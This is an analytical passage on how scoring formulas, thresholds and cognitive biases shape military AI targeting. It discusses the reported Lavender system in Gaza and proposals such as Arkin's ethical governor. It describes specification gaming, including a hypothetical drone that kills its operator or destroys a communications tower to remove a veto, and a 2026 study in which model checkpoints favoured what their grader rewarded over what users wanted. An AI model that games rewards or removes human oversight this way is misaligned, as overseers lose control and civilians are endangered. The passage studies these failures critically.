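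When a system has to choose between several strikes, designers can give it a goal function, a formula that scores each option. A simple one is:

score = military value − weight × civilian harm

Suppose option A has a military value of 10 and a civilian harm of 4, and option B has a value of 6 and a harm of 1. Holding fire scores 0.

| Weight on civilian harm | Score of A | Score of B | Best choice |
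|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| 7 | −18 | −1 | Hold fire |

A and B tie at a weight of 4/3, where 10 − 4 × weight equals 6 − weight. Below that, the system recommends A, which does four times as much harm as B. The last row applies only if somebody has listed "hold fire" as an option. If the software may choose only between A and B, it will pick B at a weight of 7, even though B scores lower than holding fire.

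Errors in measuring harm have the same effect as changing the weight, but a reviewer who checks only the weight will miss them. Suppose the weight is 1.5, but the software counts only half the people who would be hurt. A now scores 7 and B scores 5.25, so A ranks higher, as it would with a weight of 0.75.

### How a suggested weight can become an anchor

Few people have a ready answer to how much military value would justify one civilian death. Someone, perhaps an engineer who needs the software to run, has to propose a number first, and reviewers may then adjust it too little. Suppose a committee would choose a weight of 2 on its own. If the software's default is 1 and the members move only a quarter of the way towards 2, they settle on 1.25 and the system still picks A. If the default is 3, the same partial adjustment takes them to 2.75 and the system picks B.

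This extends findings about other quantities, such as the wheel-of-fortune estimates, to a setting those experiments did not cover. Some movement towards a default may be reasonable deference, as it may be with a machine's advice. To separate deference from anchoring, an experimenter could give groups of officers different random defaults, tell them the numbers were random, and see whether their final weights still differed.

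A compromise between the same two positions can also produce very different weapons, depending on the scale people use. Suppose an officer starts from a threshold of 0.5, thinks a colleague's proposal of 0.99 is too strict, and compromises halfway, at 0.745. That threshold treats a false attack as about 2.9 times as bad as a miss. If they had discussed this ratio directly, their positions would have been 1 to 1 and 99 to 1. Halfway between those is 50 to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.98.

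### When framing enters the mathematics

A goal function can be unaffected by some kinds of framing. Adding the same constant to every outcome does not change which option has the highest expected value, because it raises every option equally. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the number of people saved is always 600 minus the number who die, so software that maximises expected survivors will rank the two disease-control programmes the same way as software that minimises expected deaths.

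That protection disappears if designers program the software to score outcomes the way people tend to, as gains or losses from a reference point, with each additional unit counting for less. Suppose a commander is protecting six supply ships. One plan saves two ships for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all six and otherwise saves none. Both plans save two ships on average. Now suppose the software scores each gain or loss by the square root of its size.

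- Measured from no ships surviving, the certain plan scores √2, or 1.41, and the gamble scores √6 / 3, or 0.82. The software chooses certainty.
- Measured from all six surviving, the certain plan loses four ships and scores −√4, or −2. The gamble scores −2/3 × √6, or −1.63. The software chooses to gamble.

A designer might have a good reason to use such a curve, for instance that losing the last ship in a convoy matters more than losing the first. But that reason supports using a single curve based on the number of ships that survive, not reversing the decision when somebody redefines the starting point.

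Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for the results of its actions, often at every step. Adding the same constant to each step's reward can change the decision if some options take longer than others. Suppose a drone can attack now, which takes one step and is worth 10 points, or circle for more evidence, which takes five steps and is worth 12 because it prevents some mistakes. With no other rewards, circling scores higher. If engineers deduct one point per step to save fuel, attacking now scores 9 and circling scores 7. Any deduction above half a point per step favors attacking now. A deduction that engineers may regard as a detail about fuel therefore also determines how much evidence the drone gathers before it fires. A bonus for each step in the air would favor circling, and could lead the drone to circle without ever deciding.

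### Proxies and missing terms

Software cannot directly measure goals such as "win the battle" or "protect civilians", so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Specification gaming occurs when a system scores well on the stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

In an early case from simulated combat, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of the wargame Traveller, and won. The organisers then changed the rules to reward mobile fleets. As Lenat told Malcolm Gladwell for a 2009 article in *The New Yorker*, Eurisko's solution was for damaged ships to sink themselves, which made the remaining fleet more mobile. Lenat won again. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whose goal is the standard, because the tactic helped Lenat win but frustrated the organisers, who wanted mobile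 ships. The game gave no value to the crews' lives, so the same tactic would be a disaster for a real navy.

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. Points were a good proxy for finishing the race when people played, because they wanted to finish anyway.

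A weapon could be given a reward for every target destroyed, with no term for the target's location. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, which circles an area in search of targets. It must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and should not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation. A reward based only on destroyed targets would favour a munition that looked for targets outside its authorisation, if its controls allowed it to.

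### The drone that kills its operator

The best-known military story about specification gaming is a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. A drone earns points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator has to approve each strike. When the operator refuses, the drone kills the operator because the refusal keeps it from earning points. After its trainers penalise it for that, it destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

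News outlets reported this as an actual simulation. Hamilton then admitted misspeaking and said the Air Force had never run such an experiment, but still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had occurred. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

Its logic is sound under certain assumptions. If ten sites are worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three of the strikes, obeying earns 70 points. Killing the operator and striking every site earns 100, or 80 after a penalty of 20. The penalty would have to exceed 30 to make obedience the better choice. Even then, destroying the tower would earn the full 100 unless that also carried a penalty.

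But the drone also needs the ability to target its own side, and training or planning that leads it to discover that doing so removes the veto. A system that can only choose among radar sites cannot attack its own side. The drone also has no incentive to remove the veto if unapproved strikes earn no reward, which is one reason designers distinguish penalties from hard constraints.

Language models provide better evidence that training can lead a system to put its score ahead of its purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose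 the behaviour the grader would reward.

The experiment is useful because it separated pleasing the grader from helping users, two aims that usually produce the same behaviour. It did not involve weapons, and these versions lacked the safety training that released models receive. Still, if a military system developed a similar tendency, good results on a test range, where it is being graded, would be weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere.

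### Scores and targets in Gaza

The most detailed public account of scores and thresholds in war concerns two Israeli decision-support systems, Lavender and the Gospel. Lavender rates people, and the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from anonymous soldiers, and the Israeli military disputes central parts of it.

In Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with data about a small number of confirmed militants, then scores everyone else in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble these militants. The military can then set a threshold above which people become potential targets.

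Resemblance is a proxy for membership, and a high score does not always mean a high probability of membership. Suppose 20,000 people in a population of one million are militants, and a pattern of phone use appears in half of the militants and 1 percent of everyone else. Although the pattern is 50 times as common among militants, it would pick out 10,000 militants and 9,800 other people, so a person who shows it has only about an even chance of being a militant.

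*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, lists some of the factors that could raise a person's score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone numbers or addresses. Changing phones or addresses is a weaker sign of militancy in wartime, because much of the population could be doing it. People who flee bombing change address, and a source in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, pointed out that Palestinians change phones constantly during war.

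The software also learned a loose definition of "Hamas operative". A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data for this label included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Training on their communications would make the software more likely to flag other civilians who communicated in similar ways. Even a very high threshold would not correct this, because the people with the highest scores might closely resemble civil defence workers.

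### A threshold that moved with demand

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. If one in ten of them had no such affiliation, that would be 3,700 people.

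Officers then lowered the threshold to meet a quota. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept demanding more targets. In the cost formula, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which a shortage of targets doesn't change.

Lowering the threshold would also have made the 90 percent figure out of date. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 9,000 of them are militants. A lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 are militants. The whole list is now 75 percent accurate, but only 60 percent of the people added are militants. B. described this kind of decline, in which a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence staff. The sample of 300 cases was large enough to measure the original list, since chance alone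 would move the result by only three or four points, but it did not measure the longer one.

Even with a fixed threshold, an average of 90 percent would not mean that officers considered a false attack nine times as bad as a miss, because that ratio depends on the weakest cases on the list, which are less certain than the average.

### Counting phones and civilians

Estimates of civilian harm also relied on proxies. A soldier told Dwoskin about an order to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The method used the number of phones connected to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were currently in a district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If occupancy was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light for a building, which was enough to send the strike to a commander for a decision.

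The estimate missed children without phones and adults with flat batteries. Suppose a district normally has 10,000 residents and the tower detects 2,000 phones. The estimate is 20 percent, and the light turns green. If only one person in three has a working phone, 6,000 people are there, or 60 percent. A district with a low average can also contain a crowded building. Even if every building were at 25 percent, a block that normally houses 40 people would have ten inside. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

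Other decisions set the weight on those people. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. For a goal function to give a positive score to a strike that killed 20 civilians, it would have to weight each of them at less than one-twentieth of the operative's military value. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told Dwoskin that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a senior militant. If that older limit had anchored the army's decisions, it stopped doing so after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

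Screen Daily reports that *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, describes a 15 percent error rate as acceptable to the army. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the main issue, because the army had killed civilians in a calculated way and with full knowledge. By his account, most of the harm would have occurred even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate, because it came from the number of civilians commanders were prepared to kill along with each correct target.

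### What the Israeli military disputes

The military's account differs on basic facts. The Guardian published its full statement as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It says analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also denies having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

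The denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the commander of an Israeli military data-science centre. Abraham reports that the commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". But the lecture concerned a 2021 operation, and the commander stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the reports about how the technology works more than those about how officers used it after October 2023.

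Accounts of human review also conflict. B. told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male. Dwoskin, who interviewed more than a dozen people, reports that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. The military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. Dwoskin's sources also said that some soldiers attacked without corroboration, and that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

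Kahn and colleagues cite Dwoskin's investigation to argue that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The first claim goes further than the investigation, since practice evidently varied between units or over time. The second claim is consistent with both sets of interviews. It also means that, as with the Patriot crew in 2003, an officer's apparent automation bias may be a superior's decision about how far to trust the machine.

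The dispute resumed when *NAZA* opened in Venice in September 2026. Abraham and Szor say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers (*‘NAZA’*, 2026). The IDF spokesperson rejected the allegations and objected that nobody could verify the identities or roles of anonymous witnesses. In a longer rebuttal in October, the military denied that it had let AI select targets or had approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026). It also described the witnesses as junior personnel who mischaracterised how it approves strikes (i24NEWS, *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts*, 2026).

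The film is only partly new evidence, because Abraham and Szor had already published some of its testimony. Dwoskin's investigation is a better check, and *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, also cites its own sources for the wide use of both systems. These journalists may have spoken to some of the same people. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that people without privileged access can hardly establish what part such a system played in any particular strike. The existence of scores and adjustable thresholds is well supported, but the 90 percent accuracy figure, the 37,000 names and the frequency of strikes without real review rest on much narrower testimony.

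### More targets and less restraint

Both sides agree that the systems produced targets quickly, but the official figures differ. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once found 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, which is 730 times the earlier rate. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an earlier claim by Kohavi that the military's new targeting division found as many targets in a month as the army once had in a year, which is 12 times the earlier rate. The two claims may cover different areas and kinds of target.

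Speed became a goal in itself. A source quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues said staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The number of targets is a proxy for military progress, and people can game a proxy as readily as software can. Lowering Lavender's threshold was an easy way to raise the count, but it added the people whose identification as targets was least certain, some of whom, according to B., hardly endangered Israeli soldiers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy.

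Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that faster target production is dangerous even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits some attacks without requiring an army to carry them out. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find more targets. Decision-support systems remove that last limit, so armies can come closer to attacking everything the law allows.

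Shereshevsky illustrates the change by comparing a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the army strikes them all, and better intelligence cuts civilian deaths per strike from two to one, total civilian deaths still rise from 200 to 18,250 a year. Ben Daniel (2026) makes the same point, that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

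A goal function that scores strikes one at a time has the same gap. It does not count the people killed in earlier strikes, and it may give the ten-thousandth target as much military value as a similar one on the first day, although destroying the later target probably contributes less to winning. Every strike can pass while the campaign does more total harm than its designers would have accepted.

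Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, made the serious counterargument to Dwoskin that the faster Israel can find and destroy enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. The Israeli military also maintains that its tools have reduced collateral damage. In the example above, the faster system would cause fewer deaths only if it ended the war in about four days instead of a year. Real figures would be less extreme, but the war in Gaza had already lasted 14 months when Misztal's comments appeared.

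Shereshevsky presents the restraint argument as theory and leaves open whether armies in such a bitter conflict would have destroyed much less without these systems. An exchange reported in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and recounted by Ben Daniel supports both answers. About two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By day 35, it had struck 15,000. The shortage of approved targets had limited the bombing, and faster target production helped remove that limit. But Netanyahu had also answered Halevi, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings, which suggests that the government might have ordered heavy bombing even without a longer list.

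## Ways to specify goals and limits

According to Abraham's sources, officers lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran short of targets. Several research groups have proposed ways to make such choices before an operation and record them in a form that software can follow and other people can inspect. Four of these proposals differ in what people write down, and therefore in how a weapon behaves when events don't match what they wrote.

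| Approach | What people write, and when | How the system uses it | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Lasting prohibitions, plus obligations for each mission | Blocks an attack that breaks a prohibition or that no obligation requires | Facts missing from its sensors or maps |
| Goal function | Ethical goals for all operations, then weights for each mission | Ranks the available actions by score | Wrong weights and missing terms |
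| Advance control directive | Authorised actions and limits for a deployment, after rehearsal in simulation | Acts within what the directive authorises | Situations that the rehearsals left out |
| Structured mission orders | Phases, goals and constraints for each mission | Moves to the next phase according to how the last one ended | Breaches that the vehicle fails to recognise |

### Rules that can block an attack

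Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the ethical governor in the late 2000s with money from the US Army. Like the governor on a steam engine, it keeps a machine within set bounds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and a proposed attack has to pass four checks:

1. The system's certainty about the target must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
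2. The attack must not break any prohibition, such as the law of war's ban on attacking hospitals.
3. At least one obligation in the mission's rules of engagement must require the attack.
4. The expected harm to civilians must be acceptable given the target's military importance.

The third check prevents the system from firing merely because an attack would be lawful. This could preserve some of the restraint that Shereshevsky and Shany fear armies will lose, but only if commanders write narrow obligations. One obligation in the Georgia Tech simulations, to engage enemy convoys, would cover a great many targets.

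In the first simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because strikes near cultural property were prohibited. In the second, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

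The fourth check relies on the same kind of judgement as setting a weight. People rate a target's importance from 1 to 5, and a table shows how much civilian harm each rating allows. A rating of 2 allows only low harm, while a rating of 3 also allows medium harm. An officer who anchors on the last mission's rating of 3 could therefore permit an attack that a fresh rating of 2 would rule out.

The program also starts with the most effective weapon and considers a less effective one only if the harm is unacceptable. In the researchers' invented figures, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. If the bomb's harm fell within the limit, the program would choose it without checking how much less harm the missile would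 do.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a "responsibility advisor" that makes people accept these rules explicitly. Before a mission, an operator reads and accepts each obligation, then types their name to take responsibility. If the governor forbids an attack, two people must give coded approval to permit it, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack immediately. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wise to leave out the override that permits fire, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

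They built part of the advisor and tried it in two scenarios, with an experimenter playing an untrained user. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but the trial did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's decisions. The governor ran only in simulation, and its designers assumed software would eventually be able to identify targets accurately. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project. He did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

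### A score that ranks every action

Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO argue that people cannot write a rule for every situation, and that when two rules conflict, someone still has to weigh them against each other. They propose instead giving the system a goal function, intended to make it take the decisions that qualified people would take with enough time and information.

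Several authorities would write this function. Legislators would set the ethical goals, including the law of war, ideally for every kind of operation. The government and military authorities would add strategic goals and rules of engagement for a particular mission, and the commander would weight the mission's goals within those bounds. During the mission, the system would predict the results of each course of action and select the one with the highest score. It would explain its choice to the commander, who could approve or veto it. The commander could also ask in advance what the system would do in hypothetical situations.

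Elands and colleagues expect that courts, allies and campaign groups could inspect the ethical goals, and that legislators would be responsible for defining them. They also expect the goals to be easier to update than objectives that a manufacturer has hard-coded, because the goals would be separate from the code that works out how to achieve them. Commanders would have to state how each action serves the mission, whereas many now track effort, such as the number of sorties flown or munitions dropped. Stating the link would make a bad proxy easier to criticize, but the software would still need something measurable in place of the real goal.

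The weights also don't fully determine which plan to choose, because most actions have uncertain results. Suppose plan X has a 90 percent chance of scoring 10 and a 10 percent chance of scoring −50, while plan Y is certain to score 2. X has the better average, at 4, but Y has the better worst case. Elands and colleagues mention both ways of comparing plans but don't say who should choose between them, even though this choice determines how much risk of a disaster the system accepts.

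They acknowledge that their claims still need to be validated. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), later TNO work by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, treats control as something that several people exercise before and during a mission. Its case study applied some of the proposed design methods to a search-and-rescue task with robots and soldiers, so it offers no evidence about targeting.

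### Directives signed in advance

Some weapons react faster than a person can follow, and some underwater vehicles travel for long periods with almost nothing happening. In both cases, a commander may have no useful moment to intervene. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive, which would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do while it is out of contact. It is modelled on the advance care directives that patients use to record which treatments they want if they become unable to decide.

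The commander would prepare the directive with legal advisers and experts in simulation, technology and operations. In simulation, they would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until people could follow each decision. The directive would then set out the missions and conditions it covers, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also address inaction, such as whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help stranded civilians. Devitt argues that any justified weapon should have such a directive, but takes no position on which weapons are justified.

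The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt cites a wealth of evidence that advance care directives show no link to the outcomes that matter, and notes that decisions near the end of life change rapidly with a patient's condition. Devitt still argues that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that a machine will not deviate from the agreement. The first point is persuasive for a narrow task, such as defending a ship against missiles. The second is weaker, because a machine that cannot depart from its instructions is less able than a doctor to adapt when circumstances change. Devitt's chapter proposes a method but reports no trial of it.

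Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, give machines more freedom. They start from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. In their fictional example, a commander sends a driverless vehicle to evacuate a wounded soldier. The vehicle must stay concealed and report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message arrives.

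That seems sensible when the alternative is leaving a casualty in the woods. But a weapon that treated its limits the same way could relax them whenever communications failed, which is when nobody can stop it. An enemy can cause this by jamming the signal. Under Devitt's approach, the vehicle could take the detour only if the planners had authorised it to do so while out of contact.

### Orders that software can check

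Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School break a mission into phases, such as deploying, searching and returning. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes how each phase can end in success, failure or an exception, such as an imminent breach of an ethical constraint. The orders specify the next phase in each case. After an exception, the vehicle might hold its position and wait for instructions. The missile maker Raytheon funded the report, and one of the company's engineers is an author.

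Software can examine every path through the orders before launch because the number of phases and outcomes is limited. Eight phases with three outcomes each produce at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences if no phase repeats. Time limits stop a repeated phase from running forever. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) write in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* that the software can check that the vehicles can perform their tasks, that no path breaks a constraint and that at least one path could complete the mission.

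These proofs show that the vehicle will obey its constraints if two large assumptions hold. The vehicle must recognise when it is about to break a constraint, and the people who wrote the plan must already have resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

The researchers' logic language treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If the orders require some vehicle to watch for hospital ships but list no such vehicle, the software could infer that an unnamed one exists instead of reporting the gap. The researchers are exploring a different tool to avoid this.

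The Naval Postgraduate School has done more testing than the other groups. It ran two underwater vehicles at sea, Phoenix in the 1990s and Aries from the early 2000s, but neither vehicle's mission software included ethical constraints. For Aries, the researchers worked through every possible outcome to prove that its missions were correctly programmed. The three-outcome version has run in simulation, on an eight-phase mission to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. The school's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, also demonstrates the work with simulation playback, and a school flyer describes field experiments as the next step.

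### An uncertain ship under weights and limits

In the school's most difficult scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit a warship's signals. If a robot swarm reacts immediately, it attacks the ship, which is a war crime. Under the structured orders, a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force before the swarm can attack. A similar case with invented numbers shows how a weighted goal differs from a fixed constraint.

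Suppose a drone's software estimates a 70 percent chance that a vessel is a warship and a 30 percent chance that it is a hospital ship. The goal function gives 100 points for destroying a warship and deducts 200 for hitting a hospital ship, so attacking now scores 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, while holding fire scores 0. The drone could fly closer to identify the vessel, but a warship might escape in the meantime. The software also has a fixed constraint that forbids any attack while the chance that the target is a hospital ship exceeds 1 percent, so the drone cannot attack now even though attacking scores higher than holding fire.

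| Value of the warship | Chance it escapes during a closer look | Score for attacking now | Score for looking first | Choice by weights alone | Choice with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 35 | Look first | Look first |
| 100 | 95% | 10 | 3.5 | Attack now | Look first |
| 1,000 | 50% | 640 | 350 | Attack now | Look first |

With weights alone, a shortage of time or a more valuable target is enough to make the drone attack, although the risk to the hospital ship is the same in every row. Brutzman and colleagues (2022) criticise reward-based systems for this, warning that such systems may put a mission reward above ethical behaviour. The constraint prevents this, but in the last row it means giving up an option worth 640 points for one worth 350.

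Elands and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. Engineers would hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line", and the goal function would rank the remaining options. Here, the red line rules out the immediate attack, and the weights then give a closer look a higher score than holding fire. They accept that this method may produce lower-scoring choices, but expect people to trust the system more and understand its behaviour more quickly.

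A constraint on an uncertain fact needs a probability limit, such as 1 percent, and someone has to choose it. If the limit were zero, software that never completely rules out a hospital ship could never fire. The limit also applies to each attack separately. If a force made 100 attacks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of hitting a hospital ship, it would have a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one.

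The wording of the constraint also matters. Even an absolute rule such as "Never attack a hospital ship" wouldn't apply here if the software first labeled each vessel with its most likely identity, because it would label this one a warship. A good enough decoy could also get past the numerical limit. If its false signals reduced the estimated chance of a hospital ship to 0.5 percent, both the weights and the constraint would allow the attack.

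A rule against firing near the hospital ship's last reported position would still work, because the false signals don't change that report. However, the rule would also protect an enemy warship sailing alongside, and it would fail if the report were out of date. The Minab school strike may have involved an error of this kind. If the maps did not show a school, a governor using the same maps would have had no basis for blocking the attack.

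### Whether deciding in advance avoids bias

Elands and colleagues claim that their approach avoids the additional errors people make because of time pressure and the confusion of battle. This is plausible for some errors, such as the false report that the airliner near the Vincennes was descending. Planners can also consult lawyers and work through the same case several times, which the ship's captain had no time to do.

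Moving a decision from battle to a quiet office removes fear and reduces haste, but it leaves anchoring and framing effects in place. People in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments showed both biases without being in battle. Decisions made in advance can also cause harm, as happened with Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles, which people had set too broadly before the war.

Planning ahead may even encourage people to treat an uncertain condition as certain. In Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game, people who chose in advance treated the second stage as though they had already reached it. Planners writing a directive may likewise assume that identification is certain when they decide whether a system can attack once it has identified a warship. A better question would be whether the system may attack every vessel it identifies as a warship, given that a stated share of them will be something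 else.

Old documents can also become anchors. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious to write, and militaries to then build up a library of directives and update it. This would save work, but each new team would start from the previous team's limits, much as the Swedish intelligence officers started from earlier threat ratings. The weights in a goal function could also become anchors.

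TNO's answer is for society to keep updating its ethical goal functions, a process described in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019). Kester also co-wrote the TNO framework. Revision can correct a bad weight if people learn about the harm it causes, but evidence about mistaken strikes often arrives late or not at all. Even when it arrives, people who anchor on the old weight will change it too little.

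Stress can return during the operation. If legislators have not supplied an ethical goal function, the TNO framework lets the commander write the ethical part under time pressure, and the legislators evaluate it. The commander also approves or vetoes plans during the mission. And people can change settings they chose calmly, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's threshold. The ethical governor offers some protection because changing its law-of-war prohibitions requires two people, but its mission-specific obligations can change with every operation.

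A direct test would compare the limits officers write in advance with the decisions similar officers make under pressure in the same scenarios. None of the four groups reports such a test in these publications.

### Values without a common scale

Bellaby (2021) objects in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that somebody must choose an ethical theory before anyone can program it, and that the main theories conflict. Utilitarianism adds up benefits and harms, while Kant's ethics forbids some acts regardless of their benefits. The just war tradition has wider support as a way of judging political violence, but Bellaby doubts that even the extensive law derived from it is detailed enough to program.

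The TNO compromise partly avoids this choice because its weights resemble utilitarian reasoning and its red lines resemble absolute duties. But someone still has to decide which values become red lines and assign numbers to the rest. Many people would refuse to say how much military advantage is worth one civilian life. A defender of goal functions can reply that a commander who approves a strike expected to kill civilians has already made that trade-off, and that a written number at least lets others challenge it.

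To find the numbers, Elands and colleagues planned choice experiments, in which researchers infer how much weight people give each consequence from the options they choose. Framing is a serious problem for this method. With options like those in the disease problem, researchers would infer a different attitude to risk if they described outcomes only as lives saved than if they described them only as deaths. Using both descriptions would reveal the inconsistency, but the researchers would still have to decide which answers to put into the weapon.

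*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposes giving each member of a society a personal utility function, combining these into one, and comparing the combined function with its measurable effect on the society's well-being over time. The comparison could expose bad weights in civilian uses. In war, however, many of the people a weapon endangers belong to another society. They would have no say in the function, and their well-being would not count in the comparison unless the designers included it.

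### Overriding the system

Under the TNO framework, a person who overrides the system's plan is accountable for disregarding the limits set by legislators or military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to judicial authorities. This is meant to protect democratic control by keeping commanders from freely discarding limits that a parliament has set. Elands and colleagues also argue that resolving dilemmas beforehand relieves commanders of excessive moral pressure, which might otherwise make them "over-cautious".

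But the commander is sometimes there to be cautious. Suppose the system recommends a strike and the commander suspects that the building is a clinic. A veto may lead to an investigation, while approval follows the expected procedure. If the strike is wrong, the commander can point to a goal function that other people helped write. Since people already tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, this rule would give the commander another reason to let the strike proceed.

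Arkin and colleagues make it harder to permit a forbidden attack than to stop an attack. A single operator can stop an attack without first going through an explanation, although the console shows which mission obligations the operator is neglecting. Permitting a forbidden attack takes two people and triggers a report. TNO could likewise require immediate justification only for overrides that permit force. Stopping a weapon can also kill people, for example when it is defending a ship against a real missile, so investigators would still need to review some decisions to stop an attack afterwards.

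Bellaby raises a more basic objection to holding people responsible, arguing that operators bear the blame for decisions by learning software that they can neither control nor reasonably predict. Arkin and colleagues answered an earlier version of this argument by noting that their ethical rules are explicit and never change during a mission, and that the operator sees any changes before the next one. Structured mission orders offer similar transparency.

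That answer works for the rules but not for the target-recognition software, which may be a learned model even if the rules are not. An operator can fully understand "do not attack hospitals" and tick the box without knowing when the software will fail to recognise a hospital. Devitt warns against reducing such decisions to box-ticking, and argues that commanders can take responsibility only if they have the relevant facts about the deployment. For a learned recognition system, those facts would have to include how often it misses protected sites, and under what conditions.

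## Interfaces and training that counter bias

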